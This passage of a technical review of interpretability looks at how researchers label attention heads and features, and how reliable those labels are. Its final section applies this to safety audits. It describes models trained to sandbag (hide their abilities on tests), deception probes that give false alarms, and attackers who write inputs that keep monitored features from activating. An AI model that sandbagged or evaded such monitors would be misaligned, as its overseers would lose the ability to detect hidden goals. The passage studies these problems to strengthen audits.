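The label "suppressing head" describes head 8.9 well at the end of training, but at step 2,000 the head barely suppressed anything. The corresponding heads in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models were also almost inactive at this stage.

The contribution of the information that other heads use can also change during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with a random vector of the same length. At step 2,000, this raised the logit difference by 0.920, so the information there had been lowering it. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.126. They found similar reversals in GPT-2 and OLMo models, but didn't establish that the same mechanisms were responsible. The main models' checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, too far to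 show exactly when each change happened.

To find out how much of the recovery comes from changes within the suppressing head, the researchers copied its final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and the finished model, depending on model size. Much of the head's role therefore depends on weights it acquires during training, so a label based on one test at the final checkpoint may not apply to the same head at earlier checkpoints.

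## Describing a component over the whole input distribution

The label researchers give a component can depend as much on the text they examine as on their choice of test or checkpoint. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on a large collection of sentences, picked a neuron in the last layer and read the ten sentences that activated it most. They used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in the vector that summarises a sentence, not a neuron in an MLP block.

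Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, it responded most to sentences about someone taking an object out of a briefcase or pocket. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

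Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But the patterns changed with the collection, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in the same space, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

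The researchers attribute this partly to geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences for a given direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences close together in the space tend to be similar, so the top ten appear to share a theme.

Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this was true of 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce.

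Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice for neurons that predict a particular next token. Each neuron's top examples come from at least two of the datasets that make up the Pile. The paper concedes that a neuron could still be misinterpreted if its highest activations occurred in only one kind of text. Top examples also have a more basic limitation, even when the text is mixed, because they show only what a component does at its most extreme.

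### A procedure in five steps

Researchers could describe a component over ordinary text as follows:

1. Sample text from something close to the model's training data, and measure how much removing the component changes the loss at each token. Collect some cases at random and others for the size of the effect.
2. Group the cases by what the component reads and writes in them, not only by how the text looks to a person.
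3. State a rule for each group that specifies when the component acts, where it attends and what it writes.
4. Test the rules on new text, including examples written to break them.
5. Report how much of the component's total effect each rule explains, and how much remains unexplained.

Earlier studies did parts of this. Gould and colleagues measured the shares of several roles but grouped the cases only by their text. McDougall and colleagues attributed 76.9% of head 10.7's effect to one precise rule but did not divide the rest into other roles.

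The fourth step is easy to skip when a rule already fits every example. For the line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, only a systematic test of different years exposed the cutoff after 1986.

### How much each role matters

Let *eᵢ* be the loss at token *i* with the component removed, minus the loss with the component in place. The share of role *r* is then

share of *r* = Σ *eᵢ* over the cases of *r* / Σ *eᵢ* over all tokens

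Suppose a head has three roles, and removing it has no effect on tokens where it plays none of them. The loss is in nats, so an increase of *x* nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by *e*⁻ˣ.

| Role | How often it occurs | Loss increase in each case | Increase averaged over all tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% of tokens | 0.5 nats | 0.0100 nats | 70% |
| B | 20% of tokens | 0.02 nats | 0.0040 nats | 28% |
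| C | 0.01% of tokens | 3 nats | 0.0003 nats | 2% |

Where C occurs, removing the head cuts the probability of the right token to about 5% of its original value, compared with 61% for A and 98% for B. C has the largest effect, but the average hides it because C is so rare.

Researchers should therefore also report shares for each kind of text. Suppose all the cases of C are in legal contracts, which make up 1% of the sample. Within contracts, C then occurs on 1% of tokens and adds 0.03 nats to the average loss. If A and B are as common in contracts as elsewhere, the total there is 0.044 nats, and C's share is 68%. "Mostly A" therefore describes the head well over the whole sample but is wrong for contracts.

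The same example shows why the first step needs two kinds of sample. Ten million tokens would contain 200,000 cases of A, 2 million of B and 1,000 of C. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would include about 20 cases of A and 200 of B, and most likely none of C. The 1,000 tokens with the largest effects would all be cases of C, so someone who read only those would name the head after a role that accounts for just 2% of its total effect.

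Researchers can also sample cases with probability proportional to their effect. Of 100 such cases, about 70 would belong to A, 28 to B and 2 to C, so the sample proportions estimate the shares directly.

This works only if all the effects are positive, and real heads also make some predictions worse. Suppose the imaginary head had a fourth role, on 5% of tokens, where removing it lowered the loss by 0.1 nats. The total would fall from 0.0143 to 0.0093 nats, and A's share would rise to 108%, even though A had not changed. Reporting helpful and harmful effects separately is clearer, especially for a head like 10.7, which hurts almost as many predictions as it helps.

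The shares also depend on the kind of ablation, as they did for the successor head. Self-repair can distort the figures too, if later components compensate for the loss of one role more than for another.

Attention is easier to measure than loss, but it doesn't show which operations the model's predictions depend on. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorts the attention of every head in Mistral-7B into twelve operations and classes one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. These figures exclude the 60% of attention that went to sinks. The text came from four novels, so there was little chance of detecting a head that matches brackets in source code.

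### Looking for roles with HeadVis

HeadVis, from Luger and colleagues, mainly helps researchers find and group cases. The researcher starts from a plot of all the heads and picks one that is extreme on some measure, such as an induction score computed on ordinary text. The tool then displays text in which the head attends strongly to particular tokens. A principal component analysis of the head's queries, keys and outputs gives a first hint of whether the examples form separate groups.

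To explain one example, researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. A similar calculation shows which features the head copies or writes. Researchers can also type in their own sentences. They can rank all the heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens, which helps them find an earlier head that put information at one of those tokens.

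This worked well for an induction head, fairly well for the line width head, and less well for a middle-layer head that responds mostly to places and people. Luger and colleagues found that this last head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In a sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid.

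They called this same-set suppression, meaning that the head attends away from items that belong with the current one. The head's weights help explain why it picked out the foreign city in 98% of their test sentences. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights transform them, the similarity is −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere, so the head attends less to the country's own cities.

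The rule was much less clear on real text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. In the passage about Zambia, the rule correctly predicted the effect of replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", but it worked less well for other replacements. The median attention across the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, compared with 0.87 for "Ivory Coast". The rule seems to predict the direction of the effect but not its strength.

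The rule may explain only a small share of what the head does, even with a 98% success rate on sentences written to fit it. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated part of what the head does with places, but they did not measure how much of the head's effect on the loss this part accounts for.

### Two attempts to describe every head at once

Studying one head at a time is slow, and two papers from September 2026 describe all the heads in a model with a single method. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) start from the average attention each head gives from one token to another. They then ask how well these averages predict what the head does in a particular text.

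Suppose that when the current token is "was", a head gives, on average, 0.3 of its attention to "October" if that word is present, 0.1 to "cold" and 0.1 to "the". In a text with only these three earlier words, the method scales the averages to add up to one, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies each weight by the average vector the head writes for that word, and adds the results to get the mean-field prediction of the head's output. "Mean field" is a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average.

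The prediction does not account for word order or anything the model has computed about the particular text. In Pythia models, replacing every head's output with the prediction left the loss almost unchanged until about training step 100, even in a model with 12 billion parameters. Shortly afterwards, the replacement began to raise the loss, and the increase grew sharply around the time induction heads formed.

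In the fully trained GPT-2 small, the same replacement raised the loss by an average of 2.36 nats on ordinary text and 9.19 nats on prompts that require induction. Average attention is therefore a poor substitute for what trained heads do in a given text. It is much better at predicting the average vector for each common token at each layer. After the researchers subtracted what all the vectors had in common, the cosine similarity between predicted and measured vectors averaged 0.907 across the model's layers.

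Adler and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far their output departed from the prediction. The top 20 included three induction heads and five name movers or backup name movers. The induction heads departed from the prediction because they attended to tokens that the averages did not predict, while the name movers departed from it because they mostly attended to tokens whose vectors held information specific to the text.

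Five more of the top 20 mainly passed on the position of the token they attended to. The researchers called another four "content movers" and could not confidently characterise the last three. Many previous token heads and duplicate token heads were near the bottom. The ranking averages a head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction, so errors that vary from text to text cancel out. A previous token head can therefore rank near the bottom even if the averages predict it poorly in individual texts.

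The "content mover" labels are tentative. Head 9.8 seems to pass on a document's topic, but the researchers inferred this from the eight cases with the largest departures, which could easily represent a rare role, like C in the example above. The researchers also note that a mean field depends on the text chosen, although their predictions of average vectors held up on web pages, Wikipedia and books from before 1919.

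Cho and colleagues propose replacing the dictionary of head types with a continuous description. They apply the singular value decomposition to both halves of a head. For the QK circuit, this gives pairs of directions *qᵢ* and *kᵢ* with weights *λᵢ*. Leaving aside a constant factor, the attention score from a token with vector *h*₁ to one with vector *h*₂ is

Σᵢ *λᵢ* (*qᵢ* · *h*₁)(*kᵢ* · *h*₂)

Each pair of directions adds to the attention score only if both tokens have a component along their respective directions. The OV circuit has its own directions, which determine what the head reads and how strongly it writes it. Cho and colleagues call each head a channel and these directions its gates. For every head in Llama 3.2-1B, they had a language model describe the three strongest directions of each kind, using text that activated them.

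In head 11.25, for example, one pair of directions connects words about festivals with words for months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and this attention weakened when the researchers set the pair's weight to zero. Other directions in the head concern "position localization", which the name "Halloween head" would leave out. Because this method can give one head several descriptions, it suits polysemantic heads better than a list of types does.

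The method also gives every head a location in a space, based on its strongest query and key directions. If the location captured what a head does, neighbouring heads should attend in similar ways, but the correlation was only slight. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because heads in different layers receive inputs that are hard to compare.

The automatic descriptions also need caution. Many directions scored zero, meaning that their descriptions did not help predict which text would activate them. A high score doesn't prove that a direction has a real role, because similar methods can produce plausible descriptions of random features, much as Bolukbasi's annotators found themes in random directions. Changing a weight gives stronger evidence, but the researchers illustrate it with selected examples.

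*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out that an attention head can respond to more concepts than it has singular directions if it represents each concept by a combination of a few directions. Describing each direction separately would then split some concepts across several descriptions and mix others together in one.

### Functions spread over several heads

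All of these methods describe each head individually. If several heads carry out a function together, an accurate description of each head may still not explain the function. A layer may also have more such functions than heads, so that the functions overlap on the same heads. Researchers call this attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a constructed case in which two heads carry out five functions, which shows that attention superposition is possible in principle.

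As far as Luger and colleagues at Anthropic knew, nobody had confirmed by May 2026 that several heads in a real language model can make no sense individually but produce a clear pattern of attention together. They want an example of this. The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 decide where to break lines don't qualify, because each is understandable alone.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the most detailed candidate for a spread function, in a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method splits each weight matrix into many simple parts, each reading one direction and writing one. Training favours parts that the model needs on few inputs.

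One head in the model's second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so it could be labelled a previous token head. Several neighbouring heads also attend to recent tokens. The researchers traced this attention to one query part and one key part shared by the heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query parts made no visible difference. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from these tokens, perhaps because one head could not copy it all.

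This is good evidence that "previous token head" names one piece of a larger operation. It doesn't necessarily show superposition, because a layer can spread a function over several heads without having more functions than heads, a distinction the paper also makes. Nor is it the example Luger and colleagues want, since the strongest of these heads is easy to interpret individually.

The split into parts reproduces the model imperfectly. When the researchers kept only the parts their method marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 12% of the computation. The result for previous tokens may well still hold, because removing a single part is a much smaller change.

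*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* explains why training might not produce a separate attention head for each independent process, even when a transformer keeps the processes apart in the residual stream. Its small transformers did keep them apart, as did those in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). But a correct prediction depends only on the sum of what all the heads in a layer write, and the heads can divide the work in many ways that give the same sum.

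A simplified example shows what is fixed and what is free. Suppose the best prediction requires the model to copy 0.6 of some quantity from position *j* to position *i*. If *Aₕ* is the attention of head *h* from *i* to *j*, and *gₕ* is how strongly its OV circuit passes on that quantity, the requirement is

Σₕ *Aₕ gₕ* = 0.6

A single head with *A* = 0.6 and *g* = 1 satisfies the rule. So do two heads with *A* = 0.8, *g* = 1 and *A* = 0.2, *g* = −1, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Neither of these two heads has an attention weight of 0.6, so someone looking at their attention patterns would not find the rule in either one. The paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines attention with what the OV circuits pass on. This measure recovers the predicted computation even when the individual attention patterns are unreadable.

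In a real language model, nobody knows the right sum in advance. If a researcher can't interpret a head, the head could be polysemantic or part of a group, or the researcher could have chosen the wrong units.

### Breaking an attention layer into other units

Several methods try to find better units by learning to reproduce an attention layer from many simple pieces, only a few of which are active at any token. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to do this. But these autoencoders are applied to a layer's output, after the heads have moved the information, so their features don't explain where the heads attended or why.

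In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe multi-token transcoders, which also model how information moves between positions. Each feature is computed at the position the information comes from. A fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, learned separately for each feature, then moves it to other positions, where it adds one direction to the output. The researchers trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model at Anthropic. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

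To test whether some functions are spread across heads, they trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same accuracy, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. An autoencoder trained on two layers together also did better than two separate ones, which suggests that some functions are spread across layers as well.

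Jermyn and colleagues became more confident that attention superposition exists, though they present the work as preliminary. Their evidence is indirect. Mixing heads gave better results, but mixing could also help if two heads do the same thing. Their conclusion is therefore consistent with the later statement that no confirmed example is known.

Low-rank sparse attention (He et al.) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. In Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at each token. Unlike the pieces of a multi-token transcoder, the small heads learn their own attention patterns. Some are small versions of induction, successor and copy suppression heads.

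The method shows unusually clearly how Llama-3.1-8B moves numbers in sums. For "36+62=", three of the small heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions.

About a quarter of the small heads correspond to several original heads. He and colleagues take this as evidence of superposition, but one of their examples suggests a simpler explanation. A small head that performs induction only for the word "you" is divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M, which are both induction heads. If two heads each copy any repeated word, the copying of "you" will be spread over both.

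The "you" head also illustrates the main drawback of these three methods. Like the autoencoder features, the units of the other two methods can each write in only one direction, so they also split broad operations into pieces. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues list separate induction heads for surnames, for abbreviations, for text in Italian and for the letters "ve". Such splitting can badly distort a table of role shares. If copying accounts for 70% of a head's effect and the method splits it into 500 equal units, each unit's share is 0.14%. The head's main role then looks like 500 negligible ones, unless a researcher recognises that the units belong together.

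There may be no natural size at which to stop splitting. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by which heads they used and found that group sizes varied smoothly over a wide range. They had thought they might find many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying. They suggest that some induction features copy large amounts of information and others only a little.

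Luger and colleagues expect that a good method would split the line width head into three units but leave the answer selection head as one unit that writes in many directions. They suspect that one-direction units can't reproduce every real head well. Units with two to six directions might be enough, and people can still interpret objects of roughly that size. If some functions need nearly as many directions as a whole head has, even the right unit would be hard to describe.

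The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* partly avoids the problem. Each of its parts also writes in one direction, but the method did not keep splitting them more finely when more were available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight. The method tests whether the model still works when unneeded parts are switched off in many different combinations, which penalises dividing one operation into artificial pieces. It is unknown whether this result holds for models of practical size.

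Explaining where a head attends remains harder than explaining what it writes. He and colleagues found that their replacement lost accuracy when its QK circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single query and key directions, but could not match the originals closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not improve it.

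Luger and colleagues suggest trying the existing methods on a few well-understood early heads. The five steps apply to any unit that can be removed, so researchers could use them to compare a method's units with the original head on the same text. For the line width head, the comparison would show whether the method separates newlines, years and long words into three units, and whether any of those units also depends on other heads.

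## What single-role labels do to a safety audit

A safety audit examines a model for dangerous behaviour or hidden objectives, often before its developer releases it. Auditors who look inside the model face thousands of heads, neurons and features. They rarely have time to describe each one over the whole input distribution, so they work from labels. A label such as "deception feature" invites four conclusions:

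- The component is active, so the model is deceiving someone.
- The component is silent, so it is not.
- Removing the component will stop the deception and change nothing else.
- All the labelled components look harmless, so the model is harmless.

None of these follows from the label alone.

### When the component is active

Neuroscientists have long had the same problem with brain scans. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) criticises "reverse inference", in which researchers see activity in a brain region and infer a mental process that earlier studies linked to it. For example, one team found more activity in rats' striatum, a region associated with reward, when the rats were suckling pups than after they were given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

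This reasoning is only valid if the region is never active without the process. Otherwise, the strength of the inference follows from Bayes' rule:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) · P(process) / P(active)

where P(active) = P(active | process) · P(process) + P(active | no process) · P(no process).

Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area and language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A region in this area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that did not. The ratio of these rates, the Bayes factor, is 2.3, which counts as weak evidence. If the probability that a task involves language is 50% before the scan, activity in the region raises it to 69%.

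Auditors often have a harder task because the processes they worry about may be rare. Suppose a process occurs on 1% of tokens, and the component named after it is active on 90% of those and 5% of the rest, perhaps because the component has a second role. In 10,000 tokens, the component is active on 90 of the 100 where the process occurs and on 495 of the other 9,900. The process therefore occurs on only 90 of the 585 tokens where the component is active, or about 15%.

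This component is far more selective than Broca's area. Its Bayes factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and by the convention Poldrack uses, anything above 10 is strong evidence. The inference from activity to process still fails because the process is so rare. Researchers could choose the label in good faith if the process was much more common in their test prompts. If it occurred on half the tokens, for example, it would be occurring 95% of the time the component was active.

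| How often the process occurs | Active when it occurs | Active when it does not | Chance of the process if active | Chance of the process if silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tokens | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 1% of tokens | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1% of tokens | 20% | 5% | 4% | 0.8% |

Poldrack suggests strengthening a reverse inference by using a more selective brain region or by choosing a situation in which the inferred process is already likely. An auditor can take the second approach by examining the component only where the model's behaviour is already suspicious.

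Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can deliberately create false positives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team train five models, some of which hid their abilities on certain tests ("sandbagging"). A blue team then had to identify those models. It used deception probes, among other tools, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms because of harmless quirks that the red team had trained into models, such as overusing double negatives. Although a probe is not a component of the model, a "deception" label on a component can fail in the same way.

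### When the component is silent

In the example, the component's inactivity is more informative than its activity. The component is inactive on 9,415 of the 10,000 tokens, and the process occurs on only ten of those, so inactivity lowers the probability of the process from 1% to 0.1%. But this assumes the component is as sensitive on the audited text as it was in the original experiment. If it is active on only 20% of the tokens where the process occurs, inactivity lowers the probability only to 0.8%.

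A brain region's inactivity can be weak evidence that a function is absent. By Poldrack's counts, Broca's area was inactive in 81% of the comparisons that involved language, so finding it inactive would lower the probability that a task involved language only from 50% to 47%.

An auditor can look at many tokens instead of one. If the process occurs ten times in a text and the component has an independent 80% chance of missing each occurrence, it misses all ten about 11% of the time. But the misses are unlikely to be independent. If the model uses a different component in legal contracts, the labelled component may stay inactive through an entire contract.

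Features from sparse autoencoders can be unreliable in a similar way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns about absorption, in which a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to respond to some examples of it, and recommends measuring how many examples the feature catches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, adds that attackers who know which features a monitor uses may be able to write inputs that don't activate them.

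Studying smaller units reduces the risk of wrongly inferring a task from a unit's activity, but it can increase the risk of wrongly ruling the task out when the unit is inactive. In Poldrack's data, a cube of brain tissue 4 mm wide had a Bayes factor of 4.5 for language, compared with 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found were specific but inconsistent, so the inactivity of any one neuron is weak evidence that the model isn't doing the task.

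### Removing the component

Attempts to edit single facts show how hard it is to change only one thing in a model. ROME, a 2022 method, first looks for the MLP block that stores a fact. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the method adds noise to a prompt so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original activation of one block at a time. It edits the block whose restoration best recovers the answer.

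ROME then adds a matrix of the form *u vᵀ* to the block's output weights. For neuron activations *x*, this changes the block's output by

(*v* · *x*) *u*

The edit is meant to change one fact, but it affects every input for which *v* · *x* is not zero. Barez and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, report that ROME and its successor, MEMIT, considerably damaged models' general capabilities. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have largely reduced these side effects by accounting for where in activation space a model represents its knowledge. An edit does little damage if *v* is nearly orthogonal to the activations that other knowledge depends on.

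Some precise edits start from labels. PISCES, a method for erasing concepts, uses the descriptions of sparse autoencoder features to find those related to a concept, then removes them from the weights of MLP blocks. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, it reduces accuracy on the concept to near chance while preserving general capabilities. Researchers still had to measure the side effects to know that the edit was precise. Barez and colleagues also warn that some prompts may still bring out part of the erased knowledge.

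Removing a whole attention head is a much cruder intervention. Succession accounts for well under half of what Pythia-1.4B's successor head contributes on ordinary text, so removing the head would also harm copying and acronym completion. Li and Subramani found a specificity gap close to zero for circuits of whole components.

Barez and colleagues propose measuring the specificity of a removal as

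specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|

where the sum includes the target. Suppose removing a head lowers the score on the target by 30 points and the scores on three other tasks by 2, 3 and 5 points. The specificity is 30 / 40 = 75%. If a fourth task, which nobody thought to test, would have dropped by 20 points, the true figure is 50%. The measure therefore depends on the choice of control tasks, and a rare role that averages hide is easy to leave out.

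Removal can also fail to stop the behaviour it targets, because other components take over. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The immediate effect partly reflects disruption to other regions, so it exaggerates how much singing depends on the silenced one.

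Hu and colleagues also describe a test from research on mice. In the brain region that prepares a movement, the normal pattern of activity quickly returned after researchers silenced one side. After they silenced both sides, it did not return before the mouse had to respond. Each side could therefore restore the other. An auditor can test a head and its suspected backups in the same way, by removing each one alone and then all of them together.

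### When every label looks harmless

An audit that finds no dangerous component may have missed one. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports "we found no deception circuit", though one could be in the other 70%.

Labels can make this problem worse when auditors use them to decide which features to test. In another of the survey's examples, a safety team picks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds that none of them contributes to deception. A feature with a harmless label could still contribute, but the team would not have tested it.

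Even a complete set of accurate labels, all describing harmless functions, would not prove that a model is safe. Copying a name is harmless, but a model that writes a fraudulent letter also has to copy the victim's name. A dangerous behaviour could consist entirely of ordinary operations in an unusual combination, and labels for individual components don't describe combinations.

Careful explanations of a whole mechanism can also be incomplete. Barez et al. and Lan et al. both cite three studies of how small neural networks learn group operations, a kind of generalised arithmetic. The first two studies proposed different explanations, and the third found that both were only partly right.

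The survey recommends stating exactly what the auditors searched. For example, they could report finding no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of claiming that none exists.

### What recent audits checked

Studies from 2025 and 2026 vary in how thoroughly they test their labels. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates methods for auditing models with hidden behaviours. One of its tools gives an automated auditor labelled features from Llama 3.3 70B. The tool takes the 50 most active features at each token of 50 prompts. A second language model then discards features that seem low-level or syntactic, along with token positions whose active features don't form a coherent group.

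These filters select for relevance and coherence, but they don't test whether a label is correct. They could also hide a feature's second role. If a feature mostly responds to punctuation but is also active during the hidden behaviour, the filters may well discard it before the auditor sees it.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) includes a stronger check, which links a disparity to named features and then intervenes on the model to test the link. This can show that a feature matters for the disparity, but not that the feature's name covers everything it does.

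*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) studies how features contribute to a model's predictions and checks its feature labels in two ways. An author compared each label with the tokens the feature promotes most and checked whether the feature's contribution supported the study's interpretation. A language model also classified 91 features three times without seeing the author's labels, and the three runs agreed on 93.4% of them. This agreement shows that the model classifies consistently, but all three runs could make the same mistake. The checks affected which features the study counted as relevant evidence. In an example about a jury, it excluded a feature for "happy" and "happily" that slightly raised the logit of "guilty".

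None of these audits is known to have failed because of a wrong label. In the first phase of the sandbagging exercise, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. Taylor and colleagues mainly blame the team's reliance on transcripts and prompting, but also say the probes were hard to calibrate and validate.

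This is weak reassurance, because an audit that never tests its labels is unlikely to notice a wrong one. Labels may also have had little influence on audit results so far. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which current tools for examining a model's internals gave automated auditors no clear advantage.

### Labels as cheap hypotheses

Labels are still useful because they are easy to produce and give auditors something to test. Many also hold up when tested. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used independent component analysis, a statistical method that finds directions along which a model's activations are furthest from a normal distribution. They sampled 50 of these at random from each of three small models, and experts gave 127 of the 150 a high-confidence label.

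A second expert then tested each of the 127 labels with prompts that should activate the direction and similar prompts that should not. The tests fully supported 121 labels and partly supported the other six. For example, the direction labelled "After" scored −22.7 on "The puppy ran after the ball" (the sign is arbitrary) but only 1.5 when "through" replaced "after".

The second expert also made many labels more precise. One direction, labelled "Scientific research, Citation", responded strongly to a reference-list entry but hardly at all to a sentence about the same paper. The expert narrowed its label to the full stop after the title in such entries.

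These results are encouraging, but the second expert checked only labels that the first experts were already confident about. The 121 supported labels are 81% of the original 150. The tests also covered only what activates a direction, not what the model does with it, and they would not reveal a second role in a kind of text that the expert did not think to try.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) had much less success. It named 12 features after the stories that activated them most, with labels such as "domestic subversion via intimate voice". A judge then scored all 7,008 stories on how well they fitted each label. For 11 of the 12 features, the rank correlation between these scores and the feature's activation was between 0.00 and 0.11, so those labels barely predicted when the features were active.

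More than half of the directions that Liu and Han sampled responded mainly to particular words or short phrases, while the labels in the story study described literary qualities. Liu and Han's second expert tested labels on a few specially written prompts, while the story study compared its labels with every story in the collection. A label such as "deception" is probably closer to a literary quality than to the word "after", so auditors should not expect a success rate as high as 121 out of 127 for the labels they care about most.

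### Certifying a narrower claim

Another approach is to make a claim narrow enough to guarantee statistically. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for claims that a small set of attention heads is enough to determine an answer. In IOI, for example, they patch the chosen heads' outputs at the last token from one sentence into another that differs only in the repeated name. The patch succeeds if the model then prefers the first sentence's answer.

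The claim is that, for some set of at most *k* heads, this works on more than a given share *τ* of prompts, such as 90%. The researchers keep testing new prompts until the evidence is strong enough to certify the claim. The probability of certifying a false claim is at most *α*, which they set at 5%. If there is only one candidate set and its true success rate is *μ*, the average number of tests must be at least

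log(1/*α*) / [*μ* log(*μ*/*τ*) + (1 − *μ*) log((1 − *μ*)/(1 − *τ*))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. With a threshold of 90%, a set that succeeds 98% of the time needs at least about 60 tests, one that succeeds 92% of the time needs about 1,300, and one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests needed to certify the claim.

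He and colleagues applied this to seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using IOI, questions about capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before running the tests, they registered each claim, its candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

Researchers more often estimate a success rate from a fixed batch of prompts. In GPT-2-sized models, estimates from 100 prompts supported claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was still 16%, partly because researchers compare many sets of heads on the same prompts, so some sets pass by luck.

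Each certificate applies to one model, one task and one population of prompts. It establishes that a set of heads is enough to change the answer, but not what any of those heads does, so it doesn't justify a general role label.

Further training may also make a certificate outdated. In one training run of Pythia-160M, accuracy on IOI stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head could change the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Ten runs that differed only in their random seeds also ended with different circuits. One head was enough in two of them, while others needed two, three or possibly five.

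Showing that something does not exist takes much more work than showing that it does. One example is enough to show that a small set of heads is sufficient, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every alternative. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Showing that a model contains no dangerous circuit likewise requires ruling out every possible combination, and a large model has far too many to test.

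### What an audit report should state

Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability needs shared standards for checking its claims. They point to MIAME, a standard for the minimum information biologists should report about experiments on gene activity. They propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, from which researchers could develop guidelines, but don't prescribe detailed rules themselves.

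Lan and colleagues also want software that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warns anyone following the claim if an assumption turns out to be false. This would suit role labels well, because a label can spread through many papers while its evidence still comes from a few sentence templates. The proposal is untested, and the platform would work only if enough researchers used it. Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to find formal standards restrictive, so they recommend keeping the requirements minimal.

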